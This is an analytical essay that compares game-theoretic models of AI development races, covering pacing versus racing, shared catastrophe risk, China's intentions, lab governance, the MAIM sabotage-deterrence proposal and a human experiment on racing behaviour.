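|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has a hazard equivalent to a constant 0.9, in the middle range. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 0.400 to a firm and racing forever is worth 0.345. But a leader facing a rival that always races gets only 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up. The firms are again in a stag hunt, this time spread over time, where both would rather pace but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

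Firms can sustain pacing in the middle range if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But the model doesn't determine whether the firms will initially expect pacing or racing. If firms can respond to the whole history of play, there may be more equilibria, including one in which they take turns developing dangerously and both earn more than they would by pacing.

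"Pacing only" is also a weaker result than it sounds, because it means only that racing from every possible position is not an equilibrium. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader whose AI is already far above the threshold still races forever, because its AI would stay dangerous during a pause and a long pause would sacrifice growth. An observer who saw two firms racing therefore could not rule out a high hazard.

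The model makes definite predictions about how changes in conditions affect pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so faster safety progress makes pacing possible at lower hazards. Pacing would also be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to society as well as their lost profits.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

So far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's newest models stay hidden for a period L, until it deploys them. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − g) × L. It keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts racing too, because both firms then move at full speed.

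With the same α, β and g, a hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, their formula implies that pacing survives only if L is at most about 0.27 time units in the model. If L is longer, a secret lead is worth more than continued pacing, even though it starts a race.

The lag matters only when the hazard is intermediate. When the hazard is low, firms won't pace even if they can see everything, and when it is high enough, a firm that expects its rival to pace will do so too, no matter how long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag, which would help only if rivals learned what the evaluators found.

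In this version, racing from a level start is a Nash equilibrium at every hazard, because a firm level with a racing rival can't lower the danger by slowing down. The high-hazard result in the original version depends on a stricter definition of equilibrium, which also requires firms to choose sensibly when one of them leads. As in the deterrence games, the prediction changes with the definition.

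### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs and gives dates and percentages for it. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, uses another 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stood to gain.

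| | Three racing labs | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the dangerous period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that is best for the three labs together. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up before AI reaches its most dangerous levels. Under the rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab choosing alone bears only a third of the loss that its speed makes more likely, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. Delay would also reduce its chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5 points to the required reduction, so a racing lab accepts the month only if the hazard falls by about 8.3 points.

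The two causes reinforce each other. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, and to 33% if speed still helped but each lab counted all the hazard it added.

These numbers are based on judgments about a scenario rather than measurements, so they do not show that real labs will race at this speed. Gan assumed that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that makes this an equilibrium. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. So does a 40% risk under regulation, which Gan used to set how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

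Fitting the model requires a one-year head start to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If the contest is half as sensitive to timing, the racing period lasts 29 months and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as sensitive, the period lasts 14.6 months and the risk is 81%. The model can't fit scenarios where the risk at full speed is below about 12% or the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, because no contest of any strength then makes 50% an equilibrium.

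The 69-month figure also depends on Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months even when labs use almost none of it for research, a nearly 3,000-fold increase over the period. The model leaves out income from customers, so it can't show who would pay for this growth. If a common rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best it can achieve is a 30-month period with a 47% risk.

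### Does a worse catastrophe stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers the moment when either of two developers could deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and works with probability π (pi), in which case the first developer gets a prize V. If it fails, both developers lose D. When the second developer gets nothing from a safe deployment, the payoffs are

first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

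second: −(1 − π) × D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever developer deploys, so it cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. A developer therefore prefers to be first if V exceeds I/π, but it expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D)/π. With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 20, the two thresholds are 2 and 22. The paper calls the range between them the "suicide region", where each developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 42 and leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

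This again assumes that the rival deploys anyway, at the same risk. The paper cites a RAND Corporation model in which two players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, cooperation is stable if the catastrophe is large enough.

Even if the rival is certain to deploy, the size of the catastrophe, D, cancels out only when a developer thinks that both AGIs are equally likely to work. Suppose it thinks that its own would work with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4. Letting the rival go first would then add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". By the same algebra, a developer that thinks its rival's AGI is safer has a reason to wait, and that reason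 gets stronger as D increases.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* instead assumes that a country that pauses is slower but can still win, and that it causes no catastrophe if it does. A country that races and wins causes one with probability 0.15. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, on the same scale.

For two equally capable countries in a winner-take-all race, with fairly little luck involved, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If C is below about 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. This is the same pattern that Fudenberg and Koh found: only racing, then either outcome, then only restraint. (When one country leads, there can also be an equilibrium in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.)

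In this example, a country that pauses still beats a racing rival about 18% of the time, and the world is then safe, so C matters even against a rival that won't stop. If a pausing country could never win, it would not pause alone at any value of C, just as in *Strategic Preemption*. A mutual pause would still be stable once C was above about 2.3, because holding back would no longer let a reckless rival win. The two papers therefore disagree about whether one side's restraint leads the other to hold back and whether a cautious developer can still finish first, and both questions are open to evidence.

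*The Manhattan Trap* reaches cooperation by another route. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that this makes racing dangerous for the winner too. A rival might attack before the project was finished, the state might lose control of the AI, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own democracy. The paper therefore gives mutual restraint a payoff of 10 and a mutual race a payoff of 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table fits this argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

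With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even imperfect verification could be enough. But if mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, that chance must exceed one half. The optimistic result depends largely on the value of 10, which the paper supports with an argument about the dangers of racing rather than an estimate.

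The same paper has an example that favours developing superintelligence. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that puts its own survival first and regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control will build. The chance that China will build is fixed in this example, whereas in the payoff table China's choice depends on what it expects the United States to do.

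### Rivals, laggards and imitation

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why learning about a rival's strength can either calm a race or make it worse. States that discover they are far apart in strength compete less, since the gap is hard to close, while states that discover they are close cut precautions to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only if small leads decide the race, as they always do in the 2013 model.

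In these models each state chooses its safety level once, so it can't use the information to catch a rival cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps firms because they can respond at any time. Gan considers another kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings. No lab can then get ahead, and all three slow to the pace of the common rule. These results are compatible because they concern different information: how strong a rival is, whether it is keeping a bargain, and what it has discovered.

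In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, and each can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it knows how to make the technology safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard takes the risk only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk while it is behind, and the danger falls when it catches up. These results depend mainly on the assumption that states can wait and learn.

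*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who imitate whoever is doing well rather than calculating their best strategy. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything they have gained.

When the final prize is close and large, two safe developers share it, so each expects half. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they get there s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Everyone is better off being safe if

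p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour spreads through the population, however, only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between these values, developers would all do better if they were all safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. With five teams, the second threshold rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

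Imitation also determines which equilibrium occurs. At p = 0.7 and s = 1.5, neither two safe developers nor two unsafe ones have a reason to change, but unsafe behaviour takes over because it does better on average against a mixed population. At p = 0.8 both equilibria still exist, but safe behaviour takes over. Of the models here, only this one includes a process for selecting an equilibrium, though the result depends on developers actually learning by imitation.

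In the main version, a setback harms only the unsafe developer. If it also harms safe rivals, little changes when the prize is close, but unsafe behaviour becomes more common when the prize is far away, because being careful no longer protects a developer.

### Comparing the answers

Several of the models were not designed to cover all three questions below, and a blank means that the model does not cover that question.

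| Model | Does information about rivals help? | Do more rivals hurt? | Does higher shared risk stop the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No; it is never safer than ignorance | Usually | |
| Han and colleagues | Hardly, if the prize is close | Yes | Only if the careless developer's own risk is very high |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | | | Sometimes; it can discourage the riskiest versions |
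| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, unless small leads decide the race | | |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Yes, if it verifies restraint | | Yes, if each side trusts the other |
| *Strategic Preemption* | Partly; checks slow development but can fail near the end | | No |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Probably not (a conjecture) | Probably (a conjecture) | Yes, if the cost is high enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, at intermediate hazards | | It can, unless AI is already far above the safety threshold |
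| Gan | Yes, if labs share all their findings | Yes, in the cases calculated | It slows the race only if delay makes AI safer |

The most reliable result, which isn't in the table, is that a smaller advantage from getting ahead makes restraint easier in almost every model. In *Strategic Preemption*, the suicide region from the earlier example disappears if the second developer receives at least 48% of the prize. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain lowers the risk from 75% to 49% if the contest is otherwise unchanged. Lowering α lowers both cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

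The effect of hostility towards the rival is less consistent across the models. In the 2013 model and in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it only adds to the danger. The nearest equivalent in Fudenberg and Koh's model is β, the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25, so pacing becomes possible at lower hazards. This is because each firm gains less from racing together when the other's progress hurts it more.

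In most of the models where the number of rivals can vary, adding rivals raises the risk. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. In the 2013 model, however, extra teams can reduce the risk when capabilities are private. The pattern also rests on only a few models, because six of the nine in the table have exactly two players.

Even competition does not always make developers too reckless in these models. Han and colleagues find that when the prize is far away and setbacks are unlikely, developers can be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and encouraging speed would raise welfare. That result is unlikely to apply to a race that could cause a global catastrophe, but it shows that a race to the bottom occurs only under some conditions.

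The models differ most on the effects of better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing, because it narrows the difference in growth between racing and pacing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a technology safer can raise the total risk by tempting states to use versions they would have avoided. In Gan's model, labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it becomes a quarter more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 66%, whereas it would fall to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes a quarter less productive, because waiting then achieves less, and the risk rises to 89%.

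The charge that formal theory can yield anything is only partly right about AI race models. Once its assumptions are fixed, each model excludes some outcomes, and most disagreements between models can be traced to a particular assumption. But a commentator who chooses the model after seeing what developers do can explain racing by a low hazard, a shared catastrophe that cancels out, or mistrust in a stag hunt, and can explain restraint just as easily.

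### What an adviser would recommend

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies accept safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. If audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Based on the model, Gan favours a research limit that binds every lab, or complete and immediate publication of findings.

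An adviser who used Fudenberg and Koh's model would first check who sees the audits. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. If the hazard is intermediate, audits that showed each company what its rivals were developing could make pacing stable without a legal limit on speed, but if the hazard is low, the same disclosure would achieve nothing.

*Strategic Preemption* supports neither plan as it stands. It proposes either making developers privately liable for twice the shared loss if they deploy unsafely, or guaranteeing the loser a large part of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* would direct the effort at governments because, in its model, a country that considers losing control bad enough will support a moratorium out of self-interest.

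The models also disagree about pledges by a single company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a believable commitment. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction the rule would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to a modest cut by speeding up.

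Gan says that a voluntary pledge by all the labs would not hold either, because each could gain by breaking it. This result depends on the assumption that each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so no lab can punish another for cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a cheat by racing, and at intermediate hazards that threat makes pacing possible. An official choosing between the two recommendations would need to know how quickly a lab would notice that a rival had sped up, and how soon it could respond.

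## Do AI companies and governments fit the models' assumptions?

Most AI race models assume that each player has correct beliefs about its rivals and one consistent set of goals. Critics of deterrence theory found cases where leaders misread their opponents and governments disagreed internally. There is now enough public evidence about AI companies and the US and Chinese governments to look for the same problems there, although many of the people who supplied it have a stake in the answer.

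### Is China racing to build AGI?

Many American officials and executives believe that China is racing the United States to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this belief to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, senior Biden administration officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.

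Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

China's published plans support his view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not concentrated the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.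 Spending in China is also much lower. Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab that does want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

The best evidence on the other side is that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also said they are pursuing AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. According to *Triple Risk*, there is less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. But China is tightening its controls. It has proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, though not of anything already public, according to AsiaOne's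 *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

The Chinese state may share the companies' goal despite its low spending, though none of this evidence shows that it does. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so a government that badly wanted AGI might spend its money on cheaper uses of AI until it had better chips. It would also probably leave a secret project out of its published plans.

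The sceptical case has fewer independent sources than it seems, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind much of the Transformer article. But specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings and Stanford, whom Transformer quotes, read Chinese policy in much the same way. The evidence best fits a China where several companies want AGI while the government mainly wants economic growth from AI.

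In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. He used a definition in which a country's military spending grows by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4% or 5%. US defence spending on AI research was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request then rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. (The $5 billion and $800 million figures evidently use different definitions of AI.) Growth of 31% is fast enough for an arms race, but the definition concerns the whole military budget, of which AI is still a tiny part. Scharre's argument is therefore sound, but it has little bearing on a race to AGI, because private companies pay for most AI development.

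Scharre also warned that leaders who merely believe they are in a race may skip tests. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, were under pressure to meet a schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Correcting a mistake about China, like reassurance, would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma but could change the decision in a stag hunt. If we treat the stag hunt ranks in the earlier table as values, and q is the chance that China will be careful, being careful is worth 1 + 3q to the United States and racing is worth 2 + q. The United States should therefore be careful if q is above 0.5. If q is really 0.8 but American officials think it is 0.3, they will race and get 2.8 on average instead of 3.4.

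If China's government isn't pursuing AGI, a model of two states racing for it has the wrong players. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the race is among American companies. If so, models of competing firms, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, would fit better.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, partly because it could create one. Suppose a government announces that it must win. A rival that wasn't racing can't safely dismiss this as bluster, so it speeds up, and the first government takes the rival's response as proof that it was right. This is Jervis's spiral model, except that the rival is reacting to speeches rather than weapons.

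Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, saw something like this at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. The White House had just published an AI plan that opens with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. But this is a single comment, and American controls on chip exports had already given China a more concrete reason to compete, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the controls.

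Leaders in the crises Lebow and Stein studied mostly seem to have believed their own misjudgements. Some claims about China may be less sincere. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract, ran a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". *Triple Risk* compares such lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Most AI race models have no player who profits from a government's mistake.

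However, officials have used talk of a race to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible, including chips for Chinese AI systems. Officials may therefore often use such talk to defend choices they made for other reasons, which would limit how much of the race it can have caused.

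### Do labs know their own speed?

A lab can also be wrong about itself. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly accelerated the lab's AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

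Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

Both statements could be true. AI may have kept progress on trend when progress would otherwise have slowed, or its contribution may have grown in the weeks between the report and the interview. AI can also write a lot of code without saving much time. If coding takes a fifth of a research project's time and AI halves it, the project finishes only 10% sooner. But an outsider trying to tell whether Google was accelerating would get a different impression from each statement.

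Ignorance of this kind doesn't refute race models. In the 2013 model, teams that don't know their own capability never face a more dangerous race than teams that do. A lab that is confident and wrong is a bigger problem, because it may think it has time for safety work when it doesn't.

### Who decides inside a company?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way communication with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, was handled, and that talking to METR was part of the job (Associated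 Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company that dismisses dissenters may act more like a unitary actor, but its leaders may hear less bad news. In one example from the 2013 model, two teams went from complete safety to none because they thought disaster was half as likely as it really was. The dispute also matters for Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion that outside evaluators could help rivals see one another's progress sooner, since evaluators depend partly on what staff feel free to tell them.

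Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has divided control in a different way. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, but those shareholders will have almost no say. Under the arrangement described in Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven founders' joint company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so won't reduce their voting power. They lose control if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

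Anthropic can be modelled as a unitary actor as long as the trust and the founders agree. But a modeller can't assume that they want to maximize profit. Founders who have given away most of their shares have less money to weigh against the harm of a catastrophe, which should make them more willing to pace. They might also think the world is safer if Anthropic leads, which would make them less willing.

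### Does Washington have one goal?

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

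This could be a single strategy despite looking inconsistent, because companies are more likely to volunteer when they know that officials can compel them. Officials' stated goals are better evidence of division. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who agrees with him has little reason to deny China chips, while one who expects AGI soon has a strong reason to. Anthropic lobbies for tighter export controls, and the chipmaker Nvidia lobbies against them.

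In the simple model, these officials disagree about G, the gain from getting ahead. With C = 40 for a disaster, an official who puts G at 10 will accept a risk of up to 0.2, while one who puts it at 2 will accept only about 0.05. If racing carries a risk of 0.1, the government's choice depends on which official prevails. An average value of G for the United States would describe neither official, and a change of personnel could reverse the policy even if China's behaviour stayed the same.

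### Does competition make companies act as if rational?

The strongest reply to all this is that a company's beliefs and internal disputes don't matter much if competition punishes bad choices. Armen Alchian made this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict which road the surviving travellers will be on, although none of them calculated anything. Similarly, firms that happen to cover their costs survive, and other firms imitate them.

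In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued that rational choice theory works best where actors have little room for error. It should therefore explain firms in competitive markets better than it explains consumers, who can make poor choices for years without being forced out of the market. States are more like consumers, because they seldom disappear. The as-if defence may therefore suit AI companies better than it suited the governments in deterrence theory.

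Some evidence supports this. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which had a duty to its mission rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, and Altman returned within five days. The board had full legal authority but couldn't uphold its decision against the people who supplied the company's labour and capital.

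Founder control weakens the discipline imposed by investors and customers but doesn't remove it. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, which let him keep spending on virtual reality through years of heavy losses, but Meta also had a very profitable advertising business to pay for it. Anthropic's founders can outvote their shareholders, but they can't make anyone buy new shares or use Claude, so their freedom depends on how soon they need more money.

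In Alchian's argument, firms survive by making a profit, but an AI lab can survive large losses as long as investors expect it to lead one day. A lab that looks like a winner can therefore stay in business even if it misjudges the race.

Firms also can't learn from competition to avoid a disaster that hasn't happened. Suppose two labs start at the same size. The careful one grows by 50% a year, while the reckless one doubles every year but has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that destroys both. There is about a 90% chance that five years pass without a catastrophe, in which case the market will have rewarded recklessness, with the reckless lab more than four times as large as the careful one.

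The as-if defence therefore supports only part of what race models predict. When speed wins customers and investors, competition could plausibly push firms to hurry, whatever their leaders believe. But Fudenberg and Koh also predict that firms will pace themselves when the hazard is high, and market pressure won't produce that. Leaders would have to foresee the danger and act on it, so misperception and internal politics matter most for the models' most optimistic predictions. Han and colleagues' imitation model fits Alchian's argument better, because its setbacks happen often enough for developers to learn from them.

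### Can threats of sabotage prevent a bid for superintelligence?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied deterrence theory to AI policy in 2025. They argued that states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, at first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. They said states should make MAIM more stable by discussing limits and ways to verify them.

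MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation because AGI might leave the loser with no means of retaliating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes it would, in which case a rival has to act before the project succeeds.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%). It must then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage (60%). Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are personal judgments, but they make the prediction easier to test than a general claim that states will feel threatened.

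The evidence about China bears on the first step, because its leaders have no reason to sabotage superintelligence if they don't take it seriously. Wildeford and Delaney raised this possibility in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. That is a good reason to expect China to be capable of sabotage, but its leaders may not attempt it if they think superintelligence is science fiction.

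Leaders might also fear a rival's AGI too much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI won't make a nuclear-armed country safe to attack, because nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or keep its command systems off computer networks. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, so they might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never possible.

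Another objection is that sabotage is too weak a threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation note that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so C in the simple model is small. If G = 10 and C = 1, a state will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 0.91. A threat of missile strikes could raise C to 40 and lower the threshold to 0.2, but it would be harder to believe, because the attacker would be risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that goes ahead, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose slower and less dangerous methods.

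Critics also doubt that states could agree on when to act. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at AI research that runs without people. They add that vague limits can work too, since no one has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. Abecassis thinks the final stage could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years.

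Even a rival with enough time would have to know that the line had been crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. By Google's figure of 88%, its lab is well short of research without people. But that share could fall gradually, and the lab's statements already give different impressions of how much AI is contributing.

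Hendrycks and Khoja say it is unhelpful to test MAIM against the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, including rationality, because nuclear deterrence worked even when its assumptions were under strain. But the absence of nuclear war doesn't show which threats prevented it. Their own forecast also depends on rationality, since they write that escalation is unavoidable "if states are rational" and don't cooperate.

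MAIM is most vulnerable to Jervis's spiral. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a bid for total power. A state that thinks its own project is peaceful will see sabotage as aggression and protect its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival does this and also refuses transparency and negotiation, it will have confirmed its "belligerent intentions", but a frightened state could do all of those things too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that once projects are well protected against cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat is missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

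MAIM also treats each country as a unitary actor. Delaney thinks this is fairly accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many decisions. The US government would have to restrain those companies, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests that it sometimes can. Supporters of MAIM might also want companies to leave their systems open enough for rivals to see into and disrupt, but companies have their own reasons to keep intruders out.

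Other proposals try to reduce the value of winning rather than increase the penalty for trying. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, so that a rival couldn't expect an overwhelming advantage from reaching AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. If these measures reduced G from 10 to 2 while C stayed at 1, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.67, so a less certain threat could be enough to deter. Unlike a more believable threat of sabotage, resilience would also give a frightened state less reason to attack.

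## How do people and language models play an AI race in experiments?

An experimenter can set the prize and the risk of disaster, which nobody can measure in a real AI race. The experimenter can then tell the players the exact values and watch what they do. Researchers have tried this with pairs of people, with language models and with teams in a long role-playing game. Each setting tests different assumptions of the formal models.

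### A race between two online players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a player forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. After each round, both players could see each other's move and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

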